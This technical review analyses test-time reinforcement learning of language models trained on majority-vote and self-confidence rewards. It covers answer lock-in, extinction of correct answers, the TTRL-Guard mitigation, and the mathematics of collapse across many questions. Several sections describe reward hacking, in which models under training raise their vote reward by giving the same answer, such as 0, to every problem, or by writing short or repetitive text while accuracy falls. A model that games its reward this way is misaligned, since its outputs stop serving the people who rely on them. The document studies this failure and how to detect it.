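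The runs on single questions stopped at lock-in, so the 1,792 locked-in questions on which no answer later overtook the winner come from a separate experiment. Hwang and colleagues trained 14 sets of 64 questions past lock-in, once with plain gradient descent and once with the optimiser AdamW. Voting alone would rarely reverse a lead of that size, since an answer with a probability of 0.05 wins only about one vote in 5,000 in groups of eight. This experiment was a harder test because updates from the 63 other questions in each set also changed the shared weights.

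### No search for a wrong answer

Unlike a learned reward model, a vote on a single question does not push the policy to search for a wrong answer. The lock-in law contains no term for how attractive or how wrong an answer is. The winner depends on the initial gap, the luck of the early votes and the effects of shared weights. When a vote settles on a wrong answer, the failure is more predictable than an exploit of a reward model, because the likely winners are visible in the first samples.

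Training on many questions at once weakens the link between a question's initial votes and the answer it settles on. In the sets of 64, a question's own update supplied only 8% of the total push on its gap. The initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. Questions that settled early pushed the others towards the same letters.

### The correct-answer extinction window

Hwang and colleagues tested only single-token answers and used no clipping or KL penalty. In long reasoning, a ten-by-ten kernel can't describe how an update changes all the arguments that lead to one answer. The researchers also trained with 32-bit numbers, because rounding in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, moved the logits by more than a typical update.

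Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that write out full solutions. The researchers used the same sampling and voting method as Zuo and colleagues, but tracked each problem separately. They define the *correct-answer extinction window* as the early period in which the correct answer is still common enough to win some votes, before training suppresses it. Its length varies with the model and the problem. On MATH-500, with 30 passes through the problems, it covered roughly the first third of training.

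On the problems in this benchmark that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none of those in the final third. Lin and colleagues call a problem degraded if the model's accuracy on it started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 percentage points, and learned if accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems were degraded and 0.7% were learned.

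The ratio of 31 to 1 overstates the imbalance because the two thresholds differ. A problem that falls from 60% to 35% counts as degraded, but one that rises from 30% to 100% doesn't count as learned. The losses also depend heavily on the model. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which solved most of them reliably at the start.

Lin and colleagues detect the window without reference answers by using the *flip rate*, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while answers compete and falls once one dominates. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed.

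The flip rate falls before accuracy does because each vote combines many responses. With two answers and 65 responses per vote, the majority changes in fewer than 30% of steps once the leader's probability passes about 0.56. At that point, individual responses still differ from the leading answer 44% of the time, and most of their change is yet to come. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* similarly reports that training on majority votes changes the answer in a single sample more than it changes the vote.

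A falling flip rate doesn't show whether the winning answer is correct or whether it can still change. Lin and colleagues describe a wrong answer as locked in once it has more than half of the responses, but under the lock-in law a leading answer with a 0.51 share can still lose often. Their observation that degraded problems rarely recover is better supported than that threshold.

### What TTRL-Guard achieves

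Lin and colleagues propose TTRL-Guard, which tracks each problem's flip rate over its last five votes and changes the training in three ways. First, it reduces the weight of problems whose majority answer keeps changing. The combined objective applies this weight to the problem's whole loss as well as its rewards. Scaling the rewards alone would have almost no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Second, for problems with a flip rate above 0.3, TTRL-Guard gives a small reward to any losing answer found in at least a quarter of the responses. Third, if a problem was once contested but one answer now dominates, it skips 70% of the updates on that problem, up to a limit per step.

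The table shows the results on MATH-500. "Lost" includes both degraded problems and those with smaller declines from a middling start.

| Model and method | Lost | Learned | Reliably solved throughout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, vote alone | 60.2% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TTRL-Guard | 28.0% | 0.8% | 32.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, vote alone | 15.8% | 0.6% | 63.0% | 81.0% |
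| Qwen2.5-7B, TTRL-Guard | 5.4% | 1.0% | 68.0% | 82.0% |

The figures in the first row are hard to reconcile. Given the category thresholds and the average drop of 63 percentage points on degraded problems, accuracy over the last five checkpoints could be at most about 45%, but the reported figure is 52.1%. Perhaps that figure comes from an earlier checkpoint, or the two measurements used different samples. Either way, the mismatch makes the fall from 60.2% to 28.0% less certain.

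Gains in accuracy were smaller. TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The largest relative gain that Lin and colleagues highlight is 54%, for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025. Its accuracy there rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, which amounts to solving between two and three more of the 30 problems.

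Most of the benefit came from keeping correct answers that the model already gave. The share of MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong from start to finish hardly changed, at 36.4% without TTRL-Guard and 35.2% with it. The method can make a close vote take longer to settle, but an answer with less than a quarter of the responses gets no extra reward, and wrong runners-up receive the same help as correct ones. Lin and colleagues find it most useful when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%, and warn that its settings may need tuning for each dataset. They tested those settings by comparing accuracy on MATH-500, and this requires the reference answers that the method is meant to do without.

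## How training collapses across many questions

On a single question, the vote usually settles on one of the answers that were most common at the start. A model that trains on many questions can instead settle on an answer that was initially the most common for very few of them. The clearest example is in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, which trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 questions from physics, chemistry and biology. The vote used 16 responses per question, and the GRPO update used the first eight of them. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates.

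In two responses from update 846, the model still works out the correct answer but then gives 0 as its final answer. One question asks how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water for a mole fraction of 0.0348, and the model multiplies 0.2 moles by 342 g per mole to get 68.4 g. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against a resistance of $k$ times its speed, and the model derives $\tau_0/k$. Both responses earned a vote reward of 1 because all the sampled responses agreed on 0.

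In these experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on mathematics while its vote reward rose. However, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which its developers had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved on both mathematics and science when trained with the same reward.

Shafayat and colleagues had reported the same kind of collapse a year earlier. They trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems and tested it on three others. They used a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO, with 16 problems per update and 32 responses per problem. On two of the training sets, training on the vote reached the same peak accuracy as training on reference answers. On the largest and hardest set, the 17,398 problems of DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy of training on reference answers before declining.

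When accuracy fell, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the base model jumped suddenly. Afterwards the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The extractor can't have caused this by treating unreadable responses as agreeing, because Shafayat and colleagues counted only responses with a readable answer in the vote. The random text makes sense because the reward ignores everything before the final answer, so it does nothing to preserve the reasoning once the answer no longer depends on it.

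### Why one question at a time does not explain it

Shafayat and colleagues say training collapses because a model can earn the full reward by giving every question the same answer. But a policy that always answers 68.4 to the sucrose question and $\tau_0/k$ to the wheel question also earns the full reward, so the reward doesn't favor one policy over the other.

The single-question theory predicts the second outcome. Under this theory, the model's answers to each question move towards the leading answer for that question, so training should leave the model about as accurate as its initial votes. The theory includes no mechanism that would spread the answer 0 from one question to another.

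The timing is also hard to explain if each question collapses separately. At 16 problems per update, 400 to 600 updates cover 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or roughly half of DAPO. So when accuracy peaked, the model had probably seen no problem more than once, and a single update can't make it settle on an answer. Since the reward jumped on problems the model was seeing for the first time, the agreement must have spread from other problems through the shared weights. There were signs of this in Hwang and colleagues' sets of 64 questions, where questions that settled early pulled the others towards the same letters.

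### A parameter that every question pushes

Ding adds this sharing to the two-answer model in the simplest possible way. There are $N$ questions, each with the possible answers + and −, and the log-odds of + on question $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ affects all of them. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preference for a certain number, for short answers or for a certain format. The constant $\lambda$, which no longer denotes the learning rate, sets how strongly $v$ affects each question.

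Let $F(z)$ be the mean update for a single question, as before, and $\langle F\rangle$ its average over all the questions. If $t$ counts updates and the step size $\eta$ is small, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

In the first term, a question changes its own parameter only when it comes up in training, which happens in a fraction of updates proportional to $1/N$. The second term has no such factor because every question in every batch changes $v$. The coupling $\lambda$ is squared because a push on $z_i$ moves $v$ by $\lambda$ times as much, and the change in $v$ then moves every question by $\lambda$ times that change.

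Suppose half the questions lean towards + with log-odds of 0.5, and half towards − with log-odds of −0.5. Their pushes on $v$ cancel. If chance then shifts all the questions by +0.1, to 0.6 and −0.4, the pushes no longer cancel. For groups of three under plain REINFORCE, the first half now pushes upwards with a strength of 0.067 and the second half downwards with 0.047. The average push is +0.0096, so the shift grows. This happens because the shift moved the first half's log-odds further from zero, which strengthened their push, and the second half's closer to zero, which weakened theirs.

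A common shift shrinks when the model is already confident in its answers. If the two halves start at 2 and −2, the same shift moves them to 2.1 and −1.9, and the pushes are 0.076 upwards and 0.084 downwards. The push on a question weakens as the model becomes more confident because fewer of its samples are wrong or dissenting. The shift changes from growing to shrinking where $F$ reaches its maximum, at $z^* = \ln(2+\sqrt3) \approx 1.32$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.79 for the leading answers.

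### The critical number of questions

The shift doesn't grow forever, because each question is also becoming more confident in its own answer and will eventually pass $z^*$. Whether the model collapses depends on which process is faster. If $a$ is the size of the questions' own lean and $w$ the common shift, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w.$$

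Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and the step size:

$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

Integrating from the initial lean to $z^*$ gives the total growth, $\ln(w_{\text{end}}/w_{\text{start}}) = \lambda^2 N G$, where

$$G = \ln\frac{F(z^*)}{F(a_0)}.$$

Here $G$ measures how undecided the questions are at the start and is not the size of a group. It is large if the initial lean $a_0$ is close to zero, and zero if $a_0 = z^*$. Questions flip to the other side if the shift reaches a size of about 1. If it starts at $\delta$, a small imbalance produced by the luck of sampling, this happens when the number of questions exceeds

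$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.01$ and an initial lean of 0.5, $F(a_0)$ is 0.058, $F(z^*)$ is 0.096 and $G$ is 0.514. The formula gives $4.61/(0.04 \times 0.514)$, or 224 questions. The table shows how quickly the risk changes near 224 questions.

| Questions | Growth of the shift | Predicted size, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3.2 times | 0.03 |
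| 112 | 10 times | 0.1 |
| 224 | 100 times | 1 |
| 448 | 10,000 times | Far past the point of collapse |

Doubling the number of questions squares the growth factor, because the shared parameter has twice as long to act before the model settles on an answer to each question. Halving $\lambda$ quadruples the threshold, while starting from a shift one-tenth the size raises it by only 50%.

The formula predicts changes in the threshold better than its actual value, and 224 is somewhat too high. When Ding solved the equations without the linear approximation for the same starting point, collapse needed a little less growth, which puts the threshold near 175. In simulations with random sampling and $\lambda = 0.2$, the threshold was about 100, presumably because random variation in the sampled votes makes the initial shift larger than 0.01.

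### Simulations of the model

The simulations sampled three answers per question, counted the votes and updated on batches of 32 questions. The initial preferences were exactly balanced between + and −, and 80% of them were correct. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a lean of 0.5, the fitted threshold for collapse was 536 questions. Below it, the vote reward rose and accuracy stayed near 80%. Well above it, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every question ended with the same answer. Near the threshold, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not, and the outcome was usually clear within the first 100 of 300 passes through the data.

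Raising $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold for collapse from 5,750 questions to 60, close to the predicted inverse-square law. The leading answers' starting probability had almost as large an effect, with the threshold rising from 189 questions at 0.54 to 8,740 at 0.75. In populations that started beyond $z^*$, no question flipped, even with 16,384 questions, and training some of the smaller sets ten times longer did not change this. A mixed population could still collapse if enough of its questions were undecided. With 30% of questions close to even odds and the rest confident, the threshold was about 14,700 questions.

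Larger batches, more responses per vote and a different optimiser all raised the threshold, but none removed it. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 roughly doubled it. For GRPO, increasing the responses per vote from three to 16 raised it from 548 questions to 1,557. The optimiser had a larger effect. At $\lambda = 0.2$, Adam raised the threshold from about 100 questions to 899. Adam rescales the update to each parameter, and most language-model training uses a variant of it. Twofold to ninefold gains help, but training sets for language models often contain more than 10,000 questions.

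Sharing between questions can also protect a model from collapse. If becoming surer about one question makes the model surer of *the others' own answers*, as happens when it learns a method that works for many problems, the questions leave the undecided range sooner. Ding modeled this effect with a second shared parameter, which has its own strength $\mu$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, no run with $\mu$ at 0.05 or above collapsed, at any size up to 32,768 questions. Whether more data is dangerous therefore depends on whether the questions share a method, which can protect the model, or a preference for one answer, which drives the collapse.

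### Tests on a small Transformer

In the simulations, the coupling between questions is a chosen number. Ding tested the idea in a network that has to learn, using a two-layer Transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind language models. The network received six digits and had to answer + if the first three had a larger sum than the last three, and − otherwise. Ding trained it briefly with correct labels, then continued training with votes alone.

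One version of the network ran on each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, so any change that pushed all answers towards + cancelled out. This network collapsed in none of 168 runs without a shared direction. It collapsed in 335 of 336 runs after a shared bias of at least a set strength was added. This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the experiment removed the suspected cause and then restored it in the same architecture.

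An ordinary version, without the subtraction, also behaved as the model predicts. In one set of runs, none of the six with 16 questions collapsed, while all six with 512 or more did. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the answers less certain, increased the number of collapses.

Forecasting individual outcomes worked less well. Before each set of runs, Ding measured how strongly an update on one question moved the others, put these couplings into the simulator and recorded how often the simulation collapsed. The forecasts covered 154 combinations of network, settings and number of questions, with six runs each. The forecast collapse rate was on the correct side of 50% in 71% of the combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%.

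The predicted probabilities of collapse were unreliable and too low, averaging 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. In 43 combinations, the network mostly collapsed although the simulation predicted stability. In only one did it mostly remain stable when the simulation predicted collapse. For one confident network, $G$ was zero to three decimal places, so the shared shift should hardly have grown, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

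When one run collapsed and another didn't, the forecasts gave the collapsed run the higher probability of collapse 87% of the time. Much of that success came from identifying the networks with no shared direction, which is the easy part of the task.

Part of the error comes from treating the couplings as fixed. In one network, the protective coupling, measured relative to the part of an update that affects only its own question, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. But the couplings barely changed in the confident network that collapsed 17 times, so the error there had another cause. Ding suggests the cause was other shared directions, which move groups of questions together without pushing them all towards one answer. A developer could use such measurements to compare two training set-ups, but not to certify that 1,000 questions are safe.

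### Rise and fall in language models

Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the evidence on them comes from experiments with other aims. The most systematic are those of He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, using the vote as the reward matched or beat using reference answers on all three. Then the vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key fell.

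They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each gradient step, the KL penalty and the number of responses across five kinds of self-derived reward. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly all runs eventually declined. When they combined the most stable settings into one long run, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that such rewards always rise and then fall, and that the timing depends mainly on the model's initial knowledge. The evidence does not support "always", because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not collapse when other researchers trained it with the vote. Perhaps that model would have collapsed later, or perhaps it started confident enough to avoid collapse.

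Training set size made the sharpest difference. Ding reports that He and colleagues found training stable on 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. The shared-parameter model predicts this pattern, but the result is not a strong test of the model. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for these language models, and the model can place the threshold almost anywhere depending on its value.

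Shafayat and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the stability of small sets. When they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's responses to nearly every problem soon agreed on a single answer, but accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that the model quickly settles on an answer to each problem and then learns nothing more from the unanimous votes. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the responses still disagree. In terms of the theoretical model, training on a small set stays stable because the trained model becomes confident in its answer to each question before a habit shared across questions has time to develop.

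The timing of collapse provides a rough check that doesn't require knowing $\lambda$. Once a set is well above the threshold, the shared shift grows at a rate per update that hardly depends on the number of questions. Collapse should then come after a similar number of updates, regardless of how many times the model has seen each question.

| Training run | Questions | Updates before the decline or collapse | Passes through the data |
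|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO | 17,398 | 400–600 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B on science | 1,024 | about 500 | about 31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, most stable settings | about 17,000 | about 1,000 | about 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH | 12,000 | more than 1,500 | more than 2 |

The number of passes varies by a factor of about 80, but the number of updates varies by a factor of only three or four. That fits a change shared across questions better than overtraining on individual ones. The runs differ in model and settings, so the similarity could be partly luck. The two runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B are easier to compare because they used the same method. The model collapsed sooner on DAPO, the harder set, and Shafayat and colleagues suspect that difficulty is the reason. A model is usually less certain on harder problems, which means a larger $G$ and a lower threshold.

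By the same reasoning, a common way of choosing training questions may make collapse more likely. For the science run that ended in zeros, the researchers kept only questions that the untrained model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times out of 16. This filter makes sense when answers are graded against a key, because questions the model always or never solves provide no signal. When the reward comes from a vote, removing the questions the model confidently gets right could do harm, because in Ding's model confident questions hold back a shared shift.

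### How five rewards fail

He and colleagues compared the vote with four confidence rewards on the same model and data, tuning the settings for each. The five rewards failed in three ways.

The vote and self-certainty declined slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through DAPO. Joarder and colleagues also found a slow decline for self-certainty in the same model. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, it collapsed after about 200 updates, while the vote remained stable.

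Responses became very short when the reward was the probability of the whole response. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same effect in their tests when the reward was the logarithm of that probability. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 200-token response gets a reward of 0.00004, while a 20-token response gets 0.36.

The other two rewards were the average log-probability of the tokens and the negative of the average entropy. Because both are averages, they rise when a model adds easily predicted text, as did the frozen self-certainty score that rewarded an appended problem. Under both rewards, the model's entropy fell because it repeated itself rather than because it solved more problems.

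Brevity and repetition are also shared changes, since a model can apply them to any question. Shorter responses get a higher reward on every question from the first update, so every question moves the model in the same direction. Under a vote, by contrast, different questions initially move the model towards different answers, and one answer has to gain an advantage across questions before the model collapses to it. This may be one reason why the vote failed more slowly than three of the four confidence rewards.

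### When the model also writes the questions

Some methods use neither human-written questions nor human-written answers. One copy or role of the model writes questions, another solves them, and the solver trains on the majority vote among its own answers. He et al. describe several versions, which differ mainly in how they treat the question-writer.

R-Zero rewards the writer most for questions on which the solver's confidence is close to 50%, and penalizes it for repeating itself. SQLM similarly rewards questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. SeRL, Fang and colleagues' method, gives the writer no direct reward but filters its questions by fixed rules. None of these rewards or filters depends on whether the majority answer is correct.

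A target of 50% agreement keeps the questions useful for training, since the solver learns nothing when all its responses agree. It also selects questions whose pseudo-labels are doubtful. If half the responses agree and the rest scatter over many errors, the leading answer wins nearly every vote and may well be right. If the responses split evenly between two answers, the vote picks between them at random, and the label is right at most half the time. An ambiguous question with no correct answer can produce the same even split, and the question writer receives the same reward for it.

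The labels are therefore likely to become less accurate from round to round unless the solver improves as fast as the questions get harder. As soon as the solver grows confident on one type of question, that type brings the writer less reward, which creates an incentive to move to harder ones. The solver can be as confident on the new questions as it was in the previous round while fewer of its leading answers are correct. Types on which the solver has become confidently wrong also disappear from training, so later rounds are unlikely to correct those errors.

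In the two-answer model, questions are most dangerous at 50%, because a shift shared across questions grows fastest there. A fixed set of questions eventually leaves the undecided range, but a question writer that aims for 50% keeps adding new ones inside it. The repetition penalty doesn't help, because it applies to the questions, not the answers.

R-Zero's reward could slow a collapse into identical answers. If the solver started answering 0 to everything, its confidence would be near 100% on every question and the writer would get little reward. A question that still divided the solver's responses would bring more reward, so training would push the writer toward such questions. However, the writer is rewarded for this disagreement whether or not any of the competing answers is right.

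### How a common answer gets past the vote

Voting protects a model against odd answers that appear only once in a group, because they earn no reward and become less likely. On the sucrose question, 0 was presumably such an answer at the start. But this protection works only within one group. The model uses the same weights for every question, so if 0 is a popular answer to some other questions, rewarding it there may also make it more likely on the sucrose question.

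The two effects differ greatly in size. Suppose 0 has a probability of 0.01 on the sucrose question and another answer leads with 0.40. The vote then lowers the logit of 0 by an average of $0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.004$, in units of the step size, according to Hwang and colleagues' formula. On a question where 0 leads with 0.40, the vote raises it by $0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.24$. One such question strengthens a shared tendency to answer 0 as much as 60 questions like the sucrose one weaken it. The penalty for a rare answer is small because there are few samples to penalise.

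If all the questions affect the shared tendency equally, any answer that leads on more than about 1.6% of them gains more than it loses. Several answers can exceed this threshold at once, and the one that leads on the most questions gains fastest. In a set of science or mathematics questions, a simple number such as 0 could plausibly become the dominant answer, although nobody has traced how it did so in the Qwen2.5-3B run.

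For 0 to become as likely as the leading answer on the sucrose question, its logit must rise by $\ln(0.40/0.01) = 3.7$. Training on other questions can supply all of that increase, so 0 can become the leading answer without ever being rewarded on the sucrose question. After that, the votes on the sucrose question also favor 0, and training on it strengthens the shared tendency to answer 0.

Learning to write 0 is also a much smaller change than learning to solve 1,000 different problems. It affects only the last few tokens but raises agreement on every question, while better reasoning raises agreement only where it fixes a particular mistake. In the science run, the model wrote correct working before the zeros, which fits this explanation.

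A developer can notice this collapse without an answer key, because unrelated questions should not all have the same answer. But varied answers don't guarantee that the model has learned the task. In Ding's Transformer, a bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from giving the same answer every time but left accuracy at chance.

Once 0 has become the dominant answer, further training on votes keeps it in place. Groups that agree unanimously give no training signal, and a lone response that ends in 68.4 g is penalised for differing from the majority.

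## Why training on wrong votes can still improve a model

Training on one question changes the weights used for every question, so it can spread useful changes as well as wrong answers. A vote adds no information about its own question, because it only returns the answer that the model already gives most often. If every question settled on its leading answer, accuracy after training would end near the initial *majority accuracy*, the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. Yet in results from Zuo and colleagues, quoted in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, using 64 answers per problem, rose from 66.4% before training to 85.2% afterwards. Single responses reached 83.4% accuracy after training, which is also above the initial majority accuracy.

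Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to what they call a "Lucky Hit". On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the correct answer for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those computed from an answer key. When wrong answers are scattered, most responses differ from both the correct answer and the winning one, so they get a reward of 0 whether they are scored against the answer key or the vote.

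However, a vote can assign mostly correct rewards and still produce an entirely wrong update. Suppose all 32 responses to a question are wrong and five share the winning answer. An answer key would give every response a reward of 0, so the vote assigns the correct reward to 27 of the 32 (84%). But the key's rewards are all equal and would produce no update, while the vote gives each of the five an advantage of +2.32 and each of the others −0.43.

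### One update, many questions

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* examines batching as a possible explanation. A training step sums the gradients from many questions and then updates the weights once. In a test on eight questions with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model's output on a question changed less than twice as much after a small step along that question's own gradient as after one along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output.

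A wrong label therefore has little effect on how the model answers that question. The first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions on which the majority was wrong but at least one response was right. By the paper's first-order estimate, the vote-based update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them.

What matters is how the errors from different questions add up. Let $g_{\text{gold}}$ be the update that reference answers would produce. The update from votes splits into a part along it and a remainder $e$ at right angles to it:

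$$g_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,g_{\text{gold}} + e.$$

The *shrinkage* $s$ is the fraction of the gold update missing from the vote's update, and it acts like a lower learning rate. The *misdirection* is $R = \|e\|/\|g_{\text{gold}}\|$. Only $e$ turns the update away from the gold direction.

The length of a sum of $B$ vectors depends on how far they point the same way. If their root-mean-square length is $\ell$ and their average alignment is $\rho$, then

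$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B\,\ell^2\,\big[1+(B-1)\rho\big].$$

Unrelated vectors have $\rho = 0$, and the length of their sum grows as $\sqrt B$, as in a random walk. With any positive alignment, the length eventually grows in proportion to $B$. In a batch of 256, even an alignment of 0.02 makes the squared length of the sum about six times as large as it would be for unrelated vectors.

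Applying this to both the errors and the gold gradients gives the misdirection when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions have a wrong label:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{\ell_e^2}{\ell_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

The subscripts $e$ and $g$ stand for the errors and the gold gradients. If the errors are unrelated, so that $\rho_e = 0$, misdirection vanishes once $B$ is much larger than $1/\rho_g$, however many labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, misdirection never falls below

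$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\ell_e}{\ell_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

The table shows $R$ for an example with 40% wrong labels, equal lengths and a gold alignment of 0.02.

| Questions per update | Unrelated errors | Errors aligned as strongly as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

### Comparing votes with reference answers

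The paper measured these quantities by storing a compressed gradient for every response. An update is a weighted sum of these gradients, so the paper could use the same responses to compare the updates that each kind of reward would have produced.

Comparing two updates directly is misleading because most of each gradient is specific to its question. Even two gold updates computed from different halves of a batch had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. The paper therefore divided the questions into two halves and calculated

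$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

where $X$ is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, $Y$ is the cosine between the two gold updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between the two vote updates. This corrects for the luck of which questions fall in each half and estimates the cosine in a very large batch. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1, although a true cosine cannot exceed it.

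| Model, before training | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

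On all five models, the data show no detectable difference between the vote's direction and the gold direction. But a cosine near 1 can still mean a sizeable angle. The lower end of the interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct corresponds to 23 degrees, and even the tightest interval, for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, allows an angle of 9 degrees.

The comparison also leaves out questions on which all the responses were right or all were wrong, since an answer key gives no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions that real training on votes would include. With them included, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, while misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The part along the gold update also grew, so by the same arithmetic the angle between the two updates rose only from 22 to 28 degrees.

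### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The clearest test of the theory kept the error rate fixed and changed only which rewards were wrong. Using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the paper flipped about 20% of the gold rewards, either at random or on the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
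| Gold, flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.415 |

Random flips lower the average reward of correct responses from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$ and raise that of incorrect responses from 0 to $\varepsilon$. The gap between them shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$, or 60% of its original size at an error rate of 20%, but correct responses still earn more on average on every question. The length rule takes reward from long correct responses and gives it to short incorrect ones. This favors short responses on every question, so its errors accumulate. At an error rate of 31%, its update pointed slightly away from the gold update, with a cosine of −0.129.

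The learned reward model's cosine similarity of 0.982 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. It was measured on the untrained policy's own responses, so it has little bearing on overoptimisation, which sets in after the policy has moved to responses that the reward model misjudges. The reward model's errors were also slightly more aligned across questions than the length rule's, at 0.054 against 0.043. Presumably, many of them lay along the gold update, where they change its length but not its direction, so aligned errors are dangerous only if they point in another direction.

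For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the average alignment of gold gradients was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on questions with a wrong one. The vote's errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as those of gradients from a random reward. This makes sense if each wrong majority comes from a mistake specific to its question, such as a dropped minus sign in one problem and a miscounted case in another.

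Still, these data could not distinguish an alignment of 0.0005 from zero. In the example with 40% wrong labels, errors aligned this weakly would leave a permanent misdirection of about 0.06, which is harmless in one update but could matter over a thousand.

### Repairs on questions outside the training set

If updates carry information between questions, training on votes should correct some wrong majorities on problems the model never trained on. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes over a set of 29,000 problems and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%) and wrong on 3 of the 68 where it had been right. Chance alone changes some majorities, but when the paper compared two separate sets of 32 samples from the trained model, only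 4 of the 55 majorities that were wrong in one set were right in the other.

Three of the 134 problems also appeared in the training set, exactly or nearly, but leaving them out made little difference. The repair is therefore evidence of transfer, although 13 problems is a small number and the 95% interval for the repair rate is wide, from 11% to 29%.

He et al. also found transfer when training on a single problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 100 epochs on each of six MATH-500 problems separately, choosing problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. On two other problems, the model's greedy answers changed from wrong to right. Each update used only one question, so gradients from other questions could not have cancelled the wrong one. Training on a wrong answer must itself have helped the model on the other problems.

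The result is weaker evidence about votes than it looks, because He et al. rewarded confidence instead of agreement. The two test problems were also the two that direct training had corrected, which happened because the model's most confident responses to them were already mostly correct. General sharpening could therefore fix them whatever training produced it, but it wouldn't help on a problem where the model is more confident in a wrong answer.

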